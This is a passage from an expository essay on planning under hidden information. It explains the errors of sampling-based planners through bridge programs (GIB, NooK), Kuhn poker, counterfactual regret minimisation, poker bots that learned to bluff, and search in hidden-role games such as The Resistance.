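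A planner can also undervalue information if it considers only whether the next observation would change its decision. Suppose one option wins 50% of the time, and another wins either 75% or 25% of the time, with a 20% chance that the higher rate is the real one. A single win raises the second option's expected success rate only to 46%, so the agent would go back to the first option whether it won or lost. A rule that values one observation at a time therefore never tries the second option. But two wins in a row would raise the expected rate to 60%, enough to change the decision. Planners that search over future beliefs can take this into account, but they need much more computation.

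### Assuming that nothing will be learned

*Open-loop planning* makes the opposite mistake by committing to a fixed sequence of actions, as though the agent would observe nothing while carrying them out. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) surveys the corresponding model, the unobservable Markov decision process, which is a POMDP whose observations are all blank.

Suppose the agent facing the tiger can also walk away for nothing. An open-loop planner, which ignores observations, values listening and then opening a door at −46, because it must choose the door in advance and the tiger is behind that door half the time. It therefore walks away with 0 and gives up a plan worth 5.2. This true value lies between the open-loop planner's 0 and QMDP's 9. In any POMDP, the true value is at least the open-loop value and at most the QMDP value.

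The low estimate is also hard to compute. *Value-Function Approximations* shows that QMDP needs little more than the solution to the problem with the hidden information visible, whereas finding the best blind plan over a fixed number of steps is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for it in general. An open-loop planner may replan after each step and so use whatever it happens to see. But it will still never give up reward to make an observation, because each new plan assumes that there will be no more observations.

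### When the agent's actions don't affect what it learns

QMDP makes no error if the hidden facts are revealed after the next action, whatever that action is. Suppose a keeper always announces the tiger's position after one step. Waiting is then the right choice, because listening carries twice the penalty and the agent will be told the position anyway. QMDP also makes no error if the hidden facts don't affect the best plan. For example, an agent loses nothing by assuming that it will learn the tiger's age.

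Many problems nearly meet the first condition because the agent gets information as a by-product of ordinary actions. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) studies planners that get an explicit bonus for reducing uncertainty. It advises against the bonus in navigation problems where every move already provides a useful observation. The bonus helps in problems with separate sensing actions, such as medical diagnosis, once there are about 16 or more states.

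The difficulty also doesn't arise in a large class of business problems. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) covers problems in which the agent knows how its own system works and is uncertain only about outside events that it can't influence. For instance, a cloud company must assign each customer's virtual machine to a physical server without knowing what requests will come next. Its choice of server doesn't affect those requests or reveal anything about them. Since no action provides more information than another, the planner can't undervalue an action by ignoring what it would reveal.

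The planner can still go wrong by assuming that it will know the future in time to prepare for it. Sinclair and colleagues measure this with *hindsight bias*, the amount by which the planner overestimates the value of its chosen action minus the amount by which it overestimates the value of the best action. They prove that the planner's total loss is at most the sum of these differences over the states it visits. Large overestimates do no harm if they are equal, as in the two-road example.

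Their planner averages each option's results over the sampled futures rather than choosing the option that is best in the most futures. A sailing example shows why. With an east wind, which has a 49% chance, route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. With a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. Route 1 is faster in 51% of cases, but it takes 74.5 on average, while route 2 takes 26.5.

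The hindsight planner did well on two problems small enough to solve exactly. In a hiring problem, 100 candidates arrive one at a time, and the employer must accept or reject each on the spot, hiring at most 60. The planner came within 0.2% of the best possible result, while taking the first 60 candidates fell 22.4% short. In an airline booking problem with 100 requests, the planner fell 4.5% short, compared with 19.2% for accepting requests greedily.

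For cloud servers, solving the sampled futures at every request would take too long, so Sinclair and colleagues trained neural networks on the hindsight values in advance. In a simulation with 80 servers and real request records, their best network kept an average of 4.33 fewer servers running than Best Fit, a standard rule that puts each virtual machine where it leaves the least unused space. Knowing the entire future would have saved at most 4.96 servers. Three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods did worse than Best Fit. On records from five real clusters over 44 days, the savings ranged from 0.02 to 3.20 servers and were statistically significant in three clusters.

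However, Sinclair and colleagues also prove that in some problems where the uncertainty comes from outside events, the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose that in each round an agent can either take a certain 0.6 or call a coin toss and win 1 if it is right. Calling the toss is worth 0.5 on average. The hindsight planner values it at 1, because in each sampled future it already knows how the coin will land. The agent therefore calls the toss every time and averages 0.1 less per round than if it had taken the 0.6. It sees every toss whichever option it picks, but only after it has chosen.

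## What does computer bridge show?

Bridge makes it possible to measure what these errors cost, because a program and a human expert can play exactly the same cards.

Four players form two partnerships and get 13 cards each. They first hold an auction, where players bid by promising that their side will win at least a certain number of the 13 tricks. The final bid becomes the contract. One player from the side that made it is the declarer, and the other side's two players are the defenders. The declarer's partner, the dummy, lays their cards face up, and the declarer plays both hands. In each trick, everyone plays one card, in the suit led if they have one, and the highest card of that suit wins unless someone plays a trump. A finesse is an attempt to trap a missing high card by making the opponent who may have it play first. In "double dummy" play, every card is visible.

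Competitions reduce the luck of the deal by having different pairs play the same cards and comparing their results in International Match Points (IMPs). According to *GIB*, an expert is about 1.5 IMPs per deal better than an average club player, while the standard deviation on a single deal is about 5.5 IMPs. One evening's results are therefore weak evidence of who is better.

### GIB against problems and people

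In 1994 Bob Hamman, who had won bridge's Bermuda Bowl seven times, said of bridge programs that "they would have to improve to be hopeless." Most programs then tried to copy human players by recognising what type of hand they were facing. Ginsberg's program GIB, which he introduced in 1998, used search instead, usually solving 50 sampled deals for each decision. By 2001, all the competitive programs had switched to search.

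Ginsberg tested GIB on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 problems for the declarer. If the declarer makes a mistake, Bridge Master rearranges the defenders' cards where necessary to defeat the contract, so a lucky guess does not help. GIB solved 100 of the problems. An established rival, Bridge Baron, solved 33 according to the paper's total, although its scores for the five difficulty levels add up to 31.

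GIB solved another 16 problems, bringing its total to 64.4%, when Ginsberg gave it more time, samples of 100 deals instead of 50, and handwritten explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. The three changes seemed to help about equally, so doubling the sample probably accounted for only five or six of the extra solutions.

GIB sometimes failed to gather information, but most of its mistakes were failures to combine chances. Suppose a contract will succeed if a finesse works, which happens half the time, or if a suit divides evenly between the defenders, which happens about 36% of the time. In one line, the declarer tries the suit first and falls back on the finesse, which succeeds about 68% of the time if the two chances are independent. Another line keeps both chances open but later forces the declarer to choose one, so it succeeds at most half the time. With the cards face up,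 the solver always chooses the chance that works, so it scores both lines at 68%. This is a common bridge form of the postponed guess in Ginsberg's four-line example.

The scores at each level fit this explanation. GIB solved 31 of the 36 easiest problems but only 12 of the 36 at the third level, where more problems involve combining chances. It solved 21 at the fourth level, where problems tend to depend on complicated endings, which suit a program that searches exhaustively.

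In a match against Bridge Baron, GIB found an ending that Ginsberg had never seen in the bridge literature. It needed two of the last four tricks, and either opponent could have held the queen of clubs. It led a diamond that was certain to lose and threw the ten of clubs from dummy, so that the nine in its own hand could win a trick later. Ginsberg explains that a simple club lead worked just as well in the sampled deals where West had the queen, but only the diamond lead with the discard of the ten worked in those where East had it. Averaging finds such a play easily because it succeeds in every sampled world, while the obvious alternative fails in some of them even with the cards face up.

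These results earned GIB an invitation to a contest at the 1998 world championships in France, where it competed against 34 of the world's best card players. Each contestant played twelve declarer problems over two days. GIB used samples of 500 deals, led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. The scoring slightly favoured it, because people lost points for slow play and GIB needed only about ten minutes a problem.

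The contest tested only declarer play, and the evidence for expert strength in complete games was weaker. GIB won the 1998 computer championship in Chicago, but Levy, in *The Baron Barclay/OKbridge World Computer Bridge Championships II*, thought computers might still be a few years from expert play. GIB also lost a 14-deal exhibition to two world champions, Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, by 6.4 IMPs, but so small a margin over so few deals is almost no evidence of relative strength. Over thousands of deals on OKbridge, an internet club with about 15,000 members, early versions of GIB ranked about average.

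### Looking for the queen

A declarer can improve on a guess in the spade suit described earlier. Dummy has the king, jack, ten and seven, and the declarer has the ace, nine, eight and six. The defenders have the queen and four small spades. If the declarer leads a small spade towards dummy, West must play before dummy does. If West has the queen, the declarer can beat it with the king if West plays it, or win with the jack if West doesn't. But if East has the queen, the jack loses to it. The declarer can trap a queen in East's hand by leading the jack from dummy, but must decide which defender to play for. If the declarer starts with the spades, that decision is roughly an even guess.

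Cazenave and Ventos recommend playing the other suits first, which bridge players call discovery play. In their full hand, the declarer's side also has the ace, king and queen of each of the other suits, so it has nine certain tricks outside spades and at least three in spades. Only the thirteenth trick depends on the queen of spades. While playing the nine winners, the declarer gets clues from the defenders' cards about how many spades each started with. If West started with three and East with two, West has the queen three times in five, and if the spades were divided four and one, the defender with four has it four times in five.

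A declarer who always learned the exact division would find the queen about 67% of the time. Playing nine tricks in the other suits often leaves some doubt about the division, so the real success rate is lower, but still higher than if declarer guessed at once. If the contract is for all thirteen tricks, the delay also has no downside, since losing a single trick at any point defeats it.

PIMC would probably play this hand well by accident. Leading a heart keeps both finesses available, so the solver scores it as certain to win every trick, while an immediate finesse scores about half. The program therefore plays the other suits until it has to guess, and by then its samples reflect the cards it has seen.

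Ginsberg writes that the method never suggests an information-gathering play. It can still make one by accident, as this hand shows. He also observes that the method tends to put off important decisions and may gain information in the meantime, but generally far less than other approaches would. He calls the resulting errors in GIB's play "small but noticeable".

### Plans that win in several deals at once

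Ginsberg's remedy starts from how experts explain their play. An expert who says "I was playing for West to hold the spade queen" is describing a set of deals in which the plan works. Ginsberg calls a set of deals *achievable* if one plan wins in all of them. The deals where West has the queen may form one achievable set, and the deals where East has it may form another. A postponed guess can win in either set, but no single plan that relies on it wins in both. Ginsberg's "clever line" wins in both, so a program that compares achievable sets can distinguish it from postponing the guess.

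Computing every achievable set takes too long for a full deal. Ginsberg's program could solve positions with 32 cards left in about a minute, but each additional card made it roughly a hundred times slower. GIB therefore builds one set at a time. It goes through its sampled deals in order and adds each one to the set if a single plan could still win every deal in the set. Each step requires answering only one yes-or-no question, which an ordinary fast search can answer.

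The result depends on the order in which GIB considers the deals. Suppose West has the queen in one of six sampled deals, East has three hearts in the other five, and no plan works for both groups. If the queen deal comes first, GIB builds a set containing only that deal. It then moves the other five up the list and builds another set. Once one of the five comes first, GIB finds the plan that wins in all five. It repeats this process and keeps the most probable set it has found.

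GIB also tries to extend each set to include similar deals, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on the particular deals in its sample. If a plan works when West has two or three hearts and the next sampled deal gives West four, the program checks whether the plan can work for every deal where West has two to four.

On problem hands, the improvement was large:

| Problems | Number | Solved by sampling alone | Solved with achievable sets |
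|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master, level 1 | 36 | 31 | 36 |
| Level 2 | 36 | 23 | 34 |
| Level 3 | 36 | 12 | 34 |
| Level 4 | 36 | 21 | 31 |
| Level 5 | 36 | 13 | 28 |
| 1998 contest in France | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| A similar contest from 1990 | 18 | 8 | 14 |

On Bridge Master, the total rose from 100 to 163 out of 180, with the biggest gain at the third level. The comparison may slightly favor the new version. Ginsberg counted a line as correct if it wasn't clearly worse than another, even if it differed from the composer's answer. He says he applied this rule to everyone, but the scores for sampling alone are identical to those in his first test, so he may not have re-marked those answers.

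The 1998 experiments by Frank and colleagues, described earlier, show a similar difference on smaller problems. Ginsberg reports that their algorithm could handle only about 13 cards, or one suit. In both studies, a program that looked for one plan to cover many deals could solve most of the failed problems, so the hidden cards had not made those problems unsolvable.

The gain was much smaller in ordinary matches, where the version of GIB with achievable sets beat the version without them by about 0.1 IMPs per deal, or one-fifteenth of the gap between a club player and an expert. With a standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs per deal, a difference that small would take about 12,000 deals to reach two standard errors. Ginsberg still considered the gain significant, because GIB was already a strong player and declarer play was its best skill.

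The two results are compatible. Composers choose problem hands with a single best line, and they often hide it behind a tempting alternative. On many ordinary deals, several lines are equally good, and most of the differences between the two versions came from bidding and defence, which the new method didn't change. The match is better evidence of how much PIMC's errors hurt on average, and the problem hands are better evidence of how much they hurt when a good plan matters most.

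### Opponents who can't see the cards

Achievable sets account for what the declarer doesn't know, but the calculation still assumes that the defenders can see every card. It therefore gives the declarer no reason to hide anything from them.

Ginsberg gives three reasons for this assumption. The declaring side usually has more of the high cards, so each defender can predict the other's hand better than the declarer can. Defenders can also signal to each other through the cards they play. And in records of human play, defenders make fewer double-dummy mistakes than declarers from about the fourth trick on. He accepts that on some deals the declarer should exploit the defenders' uncertainty, but regards these as exceptions.

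One exception is the hand from Cazenave and Ventos, described earlier, where PIMC may throw away the king of spades. If the declarer keeps the king and later leads a small spade from dummy, East must decide whether to play the ace without knowing where the king is. If East holds back the ace one time in four, the king wins a trick that often. A program that assigns the king a value of zero may throw it away and keep a worthless card instead.

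Tests based on double-dummy mistakes can't detect this weakness. Ginsberg found that GIB and human declarers in high-level competition made contract-losing mistakes at similar rates throughout the play. But he notes that human declarers often try to create difficult problems for the defenders, and the comparison doesn't measure this. A trap that fools a defender doesn't change the double-dummy value of the declarer's play.

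Concealment matters in the auction too. A bid describes the bidder's hand to their partner, but the opponents hear it too, and the rules require each side to explain what its bids mean if asked. Experts therefore often avoid bids that would tell the defenders too much. GIB chooses among bids by dealing sample hands, predicting the rest of the auction from a database of about 3,000 rules, and scoring the final contract double dummy. This calculation doesn't penalize informative bids, because it assumes the defenders already know every card. Ginsberg thought achievable sets could address this problem in theory but would take too much computation.

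GIB's predictions about its opponents caused a different problem. Suppose the database wrongly predicts that opponents will respond foolishly whenever someone bids seven diamonds. A program that only looks up its own bids will rarely encounter the error, because that bid is rare. But GIB will make the bid often, because its simulations show the opponents blundering every time, even though real opponents would not. Ginsberg considered this a serious problem for any program that relies on a rough model of an opponent, since a bid may look good only because the model fails to predict the correct reply.

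Ginsberg also tried to improve GIB's defence by having it consider each sampled deal from the other players' points of view, using separate samples for each player. A good defender makes it easy for their partner to play correctly and hard for the declarer, which requires considering what each of them knows. The extra computation forced GIB to use much smaller samples, and its results got worse by about 0.05 IMPs per deal. Ginsberg expected faster computers to change this. He also expected his methods to suit other trick-taking games, such as hearts, better than poker, where players have to exploit what their opponents can't see.

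### NooK and the eight champions

In March 2022, the French start-up NukkAI announced that its program NooK had beaten eight world champions. *Bridge to Explainable AI* names Véronique Ventos, who co-wrote the paper with the discarded king, as one of NooK's builders. It says the program won at "a core aspect of the game", not at bridge as a whole.

The organisers left out the auction and fixed every contract in advance. Each champion played their own cards and the dummy's against a pair of robots, according to Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*, which quotes *The Guardian*. NooK also played against robots, never directly against a champion. The event covered 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, and NooK won 67 of the sets, or about 84%. ZME Science (2022) adds that the robots were the best available but weaker than human experts.

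The result is strong evidence that a program can surpass champions as declarer under these conditions. It is much weaker evidence about concealment, because NooK had no auction in which to reveal or hide its cards and did not have to defend with a partner. Fortune (2022) quotes similar objections from Noam Brown, a researcher at Meta, who called bidding "the hardest part" and said that adaptable humans are much harder to play with than a fixed bot.

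NooK's win also isn't a clear success for PIMC. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, says the program is based on probabilistic inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that its developers consider easier for people to understand. Sampling and double-dummy solving had still remained the standard approach for two decades after GIB. In the later version of their paper, Cazenave and Ventos still call PIMC the state of the art in computer bridge and say bridge programs are not yet superhuman.

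Brown likewise called the complete game of bridge "an unsolved challenge for A.I." in March 2022. His comment predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show how well they would play. A fuller test than NooK's would require a program to bid, defend and play as declarer against human champions who could adapt to it.

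## What does poker show about hiding information?

A poker player depends far more on the opponent's ignorance than a bridge declarer does. The declarer can do well without considering what the defenders know, because much of the job is finding a line of play that works against the cards they actually hold. PIMC assigns no value to an opponent's ignorance, because the opponent also sees all the cards in every world it solves.

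In the rock-paper-scissors variant from Arjonilla and colleagues, described earlier, the planner accepts a loss of 0.6 to leave a fair game because it plans as if the opponent will see and beat any throw. It would accept any loss smaller than 1 to leave. If leaving meant a larger loss and the planner stayed, all three throws would still score −1, so it would have no reason to vary them. A program that breaks ties by taking the first option on its list would throw rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would beat it every time, as the planner had assumed.

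*The Role of Imperfect Information*, a book chapter on game search, concludes that this kind of sampling can't correctly value a move meant to deceive. *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games* adds that a planner that samples this way won't try to inform a partner, because it assumes the partner already has the information.

### Kuhn poker with the cards face up

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, the ante, and gets one card, while the third card stays hidden. The first player may bet one more chip or check, which means passing without betting. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante or calls by matching the bet. After a check, the second player may also check or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must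 fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. According to *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), the complete game tree has 55 nodes.

Suppose PIMC plays second and gives equal weight to the two cards the opponent might hold. Solving both worlds face up gives these scores, in chips:

| PIMC's situation | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | Bet −2, check −1 | Check |
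| Queen, after a check | Bet −0.5, check 0 | Check |
| King, after a check | Bet 1, check 1 | Tie |
| Jack, facing a bet | Call −2, fold −1 | Fold |
| Queen, facing a bet | Call 0, fold −1 | Call |
| King, facing a bet | Call 2, fold −1 | Call |

The jack can't win a comparison of cards, so the only reason to bet it is that the opponent might fold a better card. In a solved world the opponent sees the jack and calls, so PIMC never bluffs. Betting the king has no benefit in a solved world either, because the opponent sees the king and folds.

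With the queen, PIMC calls every bet. Calling wins 2 chips if the opponent has the jack and loses 2 if the opponent has the king, which averages 0. That average would be correct against someone who bets the two cards equally often. PIMC makes a mistake because its belief about the opponent's card doesn't account for the bet (non-locality). Strategy fusion plays no part here, since no decisions remain after the call.

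An opponent can exploit this by always betting the king, checking everything else, and folding to any bet. There are six equally likely deals, and each player has the higher card in three of them. The winner takes one chip in five of the deals. In the sixth, the opponent has the king and PIMC has the queen, so PIMC calls the bet and loses two chips. Over the six deals, PIMC wins three chips and loses four, an average loss of 1/6 of a chip per game.

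Long and colleagues measured the same loss. They compared how PIMC and a random player did against two opponents. One played a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The other played the best response to the strategy it was facing.

| Player | Average result against equilibrium | Average result against best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random, playing first | −0.161 | −0.417 |
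| Random, playing second | −0.130 | −0.500 |
| PIMC, playing first | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| PIMC, playing second | +0.056 | −0.166 |

With perfect play on both sides, the second player wins 1/18 of a chip per game, or about 0.056. PIMC's exploitability as second player, the amount a well-informed opponent can gain beyond that fair value, is therefore about 0.22 chips a game. When PIMC plays first, always calling with the queen should also lose 1/6 of a chip, but the measured loss is half that, and Long and colleagues do not explain the difference.

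PIMC doesn't lose anything to the equilibrium player. When that player bets, it has the king three times as often as it is bluffing with the jack. Calling with the queen then loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding, so always calling does no harm. The result of +0.056 depends on PIMC betting the king when it rates betting and checking equally. If it checked instead, it would give up at least 1/18 of a chip per game, which is its whole advantage.

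A test against an equilibrium player can miss a serious weakness in PIMC, because to exploit that weakness an opponent has to depart from the equilibrium and adapt to PIMC's play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program to exploit weak play.

### Why a weak hand should sometimes bet

Suppose the second player always bets the king after a check and bets the jack with probability *p*. A first player with the queen gains 2 chips by calling when the second player has the jack and loses 2 by calling when the second player has the king. Weighted by how often the second player bets each card, the average result of calling is (2*p* − 2)/(1 + *p*) chips, and the result of folding is −1. The two are equal when *p* = 1/3.

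At that rate, a first player holding the queen does no better by calling than by folding. Folding gives up the ante when the second player has the jack, and calling loses an extra chip when the second player has the king. If the first player checks every hand, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per game either way.

In Kuhn poker, if the second player never bluffed, the first player could break even by checking every hand and calling bets only with the king. The second player's entire advantage therefore comes from bluffing. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) credits Kuhn with first observing that bluffing, which looks like a matter of psychology, is part of optimal play.

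Poker players call the set of hands someone might hold a *range*. Hot Air's *The science of winning poker* (2013) describes the practical version of Kuhn's result, which players call balancing. If a player goes all-in only with superb hands, observant opponents will fold everything except their own superb hands. Making the same bet with some weak hands makes it harder for them to know when to fold.

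A planner that considers only the cards it holds can't work this out, because the right way to play a jack depends on how it would have played a king and on the opponent not knowing which of the two it has.

### Learning to bluff through regret

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2008, plans for all these hands together. The program plays against itself repeatedly and keeps a running score for every action at every information set.

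In each round, it values action *a* at information set *I* as

*v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ *q*(*h*) · *u*(*h*, *a*), summed over the situations *h* in *I*.

Here *q*(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent's current strategy would bring the game to *h* if the player were trying to get there. The term *u*(*h*, *a*) is the expected payoff if the player takes *a* at *h* and everyone then follows their current strategies. An action's *regret* is how much better it would have done than the player's actual mix of actions, added up over all rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret.

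Suppose both players of Kuhn poker start by acting at random. After a check, bluffing with the jack is worth −0.5, because the opponent folds half the time, while checking is worth −1. The regret for not bluffing grows, so the player with the jack starts to bluff more. Half the bets that a player with the queen faces are bluffs, so that player starts to call more. Bluffs then begin to fail, and the regret for bluffing grows. The strategies may keep swinging back and forth, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the second player ends up bluffing with the jack a third of the time, without the program having been told to bluff.

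CFR avoids both of the errors Frank and Basin identified. The strategies behind *u* must be the same in every situation within an information set, so the program can't assume a player knows something they don't. The weights *q* change whenever the opponent's strategy changes, so if the opponent never bluffs, a bet soon becomes evidence of the king.

CFR's drawback is that it has to cover the whole game. Long and colleagues say that its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, and its running time in proportion to the number of game states times the square of the number of information sets. Even so, CFR helped researchers move from poker games with about ten million states in 2003 to games with a trillion states in 2008.

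### From Kuhn poker to Texas Hold'em

In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share up to five face-up cards, and there are four rounds of betting. *The Role of Imperfect Information* describes an early University of Alberta program that kept a weight for each of the 1,225 hands an opponent could hold. Suppose the program has two nines and raises, and the opponent raises again. If the program's model predicts that this opponent re-raises only with hands that win at least 60% of the time, the program shifts weight to pairs, hands with an ace and a few hands with a king.

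PIMC lacked this kind of inference when it called with the queen. A program can use it to estimate what the opponent has, but not to disguise its own hand. To disguise the program's hand, the Alberta group computed equilibrium strategies for a simplified version of two-player Hold'em and used them in the real game.

Simplifying the game in this way, called abstraction, became standard. Long and colleagues explain that it suits poker because a bet doesn't directly reveal a card, whereas every play in bridge or skat does. The program Cepheus played two-player Hold'em with fixed bet sizes against itself, and Popular Science's *The Computer That Taught Itself To Bluff* reports that it learned to bluff over trillions of practice rounds. It also learned to slow-play, which means betting weakly with a strong hand.

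In 2017, two programs beat professionals at two-player poker without betting limits, which allows far more possible bets. DeepStack, developed at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, looked a few moves ahead and used a neural network to estimate each hand's value at the end of that search. The network's inputs included both players' ranges because the value of a poker position depends on them.

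The other program, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top players over 20 days. It relied heavily on abstraction. *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games* gives the example of treating three aces with a seven and a two the same as three aces with a seven and a four, and a $200 bet the same as a $201 bet. When an opponent seemed to be exploiting these approximations, Libratus spent extra computation on a more precise answer. The whole effort took about 25 million hours of processor time.

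Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player Hold'em in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose on average, so the evidence for Pluribus's approach came mainly from its results. When planning, all three programs considered the other hands they might have held as well as their actual hand.

### Is it better to assume a brilliant opponent or a careless one?

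PIMC models opponents as seeing too much, so a natural remedy is to assume that they know less. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian compared two extreme assumptions about the opponent in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*. A "paranoid" player expects the worst move the opponent could make, in the worst situation consistent with what the player has seen. An "overconfident" player expects the opponent to move at random. PIMC's overconfidence is different, because it comes from assuming that the player will learn the hidden facts.

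Two assumptions were tested on games that hid anywhere from none to all of each player's moves. An overconfident player assumes its opponent moves at random, and a paranoid player assumes its opponent makes the best possible moves. When every move was visible and the only outcomes were winning and losing, the two players did equally well. Theory predicts this because a forced win is certain even against a random opponent, while any other move leaves some chance of losing. When the game hid some moves, the overconfident player usually won more. The exceptions came in a simplified version of the board game kalah, where the paranoid player did better when each turn offered only two moves and the game hid 20% or 40% of them.

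The same pattern appeared in kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces. The overconfident player outscored the paranoid player at all nine combinations of search depth, by 0.084 to 0.278 points a game. Against a third program, it also did better than the paranoid player when searching one or two moves deep, but there was no clear difference at three.

Parker and colleagues' explanation resembles the rock-paper-scissors example. In kriegspiel, nearly every information set includes some position that is already lost. The paranoid player therefore scores every move as a loss and chooses at random. It also rejects a move that wins in thousands of possible positions if the move loses in one. A smaller sample can even improve its play by leaving out that one position.

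The random-opponent assumption did well in these tests partly because its rivals were weak. It does much worse in Kuhn poker against an opponent who adapts. The following table shows the results of applying each assumption to the second player, using the same arithmetic as before.

| Second player's assumption | Jack after a check | Queen facing a bet | Result against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
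| Opponent sees all the cards (PIMC) | Never bets | Always calls | −1/6 |
| Worst case (paranoid) | Never bets | Always folds | −1/6 |
| Random moves (overconfident) | Always bets | Always calls | −1/3 |
| Equilibrium | Bets 1/3 of the time | Calls 1/3 of the time | +1/18 |

The overconfident player bets every card after a check because it expects the opponent to fold half the time. An opponent can exploit this by checking, then calling with the queen or king. The paranoid player has the opposite weakness, since an opponent can bluff with the jack and make it fold a queen. So Parker and colleagues' results are good evidence against assuming the worst when a game hides a lot, but they don't show that it's safe to model an opponent who can learn as playing randomly.

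Researchers still regard the first assumption, that the opponent has perfect information, as a problem. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a superhuman program for another hidden-piece form of chess and calls this assumption pessimistic.

### Can bluffing emerge from search?

Whitehouse (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty*, tried to produce bluffing with a general search method, without solving the whole game. He worked with Peter Cowling and Edward Powley on information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS), which samples worlds as PIMC does but combines the results in shared trees, so the searching player must act the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

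The basic version still can't bluff. It samples only worlds that fit what the player knows, so the player's own cards are the same in every sample. As the search goes on, the simulated opponents adapt to those cards and in effect learn what the player is holding.

In a game of four-in-a-row on a small board with hidden moves, giving both players more than about 1.5 seconds per move made ISMCTS increasingly weak relative to PIMC. ISMCTS often wrongly concluded that it had already lost to an all-knowing opponent, and then played at random. PIMC's assumption that both sides could see everything was equally false, but it didn't make the game look hopeless.

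Even programs that could see the hidden moves did worse for assuming that their opponents could too. They lost none of their 37,880 games, but they settled for draws in positions where an opponent who couldn't see the board would probably have made a mistake.

Randomising the player's own cards in the samples isn't enough by itself, because the player would then plan as if it were about to forget what it held. Whitehouse added a second set of samples in which the player's own hidden facts vary. The simulated opponents learn from these samples how to act without knowing those facts, while the player still uses them to choose its own move.

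He tested this on The Resistance, a party game in which two of five players are secretly spies. The players vote on teams to send on missions, and spies on a team can sabotage it. The spies win if three missions fail before three succeed. Each result below comes from 1,000 games.

| Spies' method | Do the other players infer who the spies are? | Games won by spies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search | No | 71.7% |
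| Basic search | Yes | 5.3% |
| Search that also varies their own identity (three versions) | Yes | 9.0% to 11.9% |
| The same, with an added bluffing rule | Yes | 37.0% |

The largest gain came from a bluffing rule that Whitehouse wrote into the program. It takes the best-scoring move and any that score almost as well, and picks the one that the search tried most often across all the identities the player might have had. A spy therefore tends to act as a loyal player would when doing so lowers the move's score only slightly. The spies who varied their identities also had twice as much search time in this test, but the bluffing rule kept a large advantage over the basic search when he gave all the players the same number of simulations, from 5,000 to 200,000.

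With much larger budgets, one version without the rule overtook it. This is the best evidence in his work that bluffing can emerge from search alone, but it took a lot of computation for a simple party game. A million simulations needed about ten seconds per decision and a gigabyte of memory on a desktop computer. The basic spies also improved slowly with larger budgets, but this may have been accidental. Whitehouse suggests that they evaluated the game as lost and began to play randomly, which made them harder to identify.

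Equilibrium methods can also handle games of this kind. According to MIT's *bot can beat humans multiplayer hidden role games*, the program DeepRole combines CFR with deductive reasoning about which side each player is on.

The bluffing rule made little difference in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive, Mr X, whose position is usually hidden. Against detectives who drew inferences from his moves, Mr X won 14.3% of games with the basic search and 14.9% with the bluffing rule. Three other versions varied his position in the samples without using the rule. He won about 20% of games with two of them, but only 14.6% with the third. Whitehouse suggests that Mr X gains more from keeping as many possible locations open as he can than from making the detectives believe he is in a particular wrong place, so a simple rule that favours moves with many possible destinations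 may hide him better than a bluff.

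## Which problems can be planned this way with little loss?

PIMC loses heavily to a poker player who adapts to it, but its faults make very little difference to GIB's results in ordinary bridge matches. Long and colleagues tried to predict in which games PIMC would do badly. They looked for simple features of a game that make harmful cases of strategy fusion and non-locality more likely, and that a program can estimate by playing the game out at random. They didn't count the cases directly because that is hard to do in a game too large to solve, and because both faults can occur without changing the move.

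### Three properties of a game

*Leaf correlation* is the probability that the player making the last choice in a game gets the same payoff whatever they pick. (The "leaves" of a game tree are its final positions.)

*Bias* is the share of those already decided endings that a given player wins. At 0.5 the game favours neither player, and at 0 or 1 a single player wins them all.

The *disambiguation factor* describes how quickly a player's information set shrinks from one turn to the next. It is 0 if players learn nothing directly about the hidden facts until the end, as in Kuhn poker, and 1 if they learn everything immediately. Trick-taking card games lie in between, because each card played rules out some possible deals.

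To see how these properties affect PIMC, Long and colleagues generated artificial games in which they could set the value of each property. Chance first gives each player one of eight private situations, which makes 64 combinations. The players then take turns choosing left or right, for eight moves in total, and each sees the other's moves. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Before each move, the program splits the moving player's information set in half with a probability equal to the disambiguation factor, and it may then split the halves in the same way. With a factor of 0.6, the splitting before one move shrinks a set of eight worlds to about 4.7 on average.

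For each combination of values, they generated 10,000 games and had PIMC play each one twice, once from each side, against an equilibrium strategy computed with CFR. A perfect player would therefore average 0. They also tested a player who moved at random. PIMC's average loss was at most about 0.2 points a game, while the random player's reached about 0.9, according to the fuller account of the study in Long's thesis, *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player* (2011).

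### Why the last decision matters so much

PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. Long and colleagues' explanation is that it always expects the important decision to come later.

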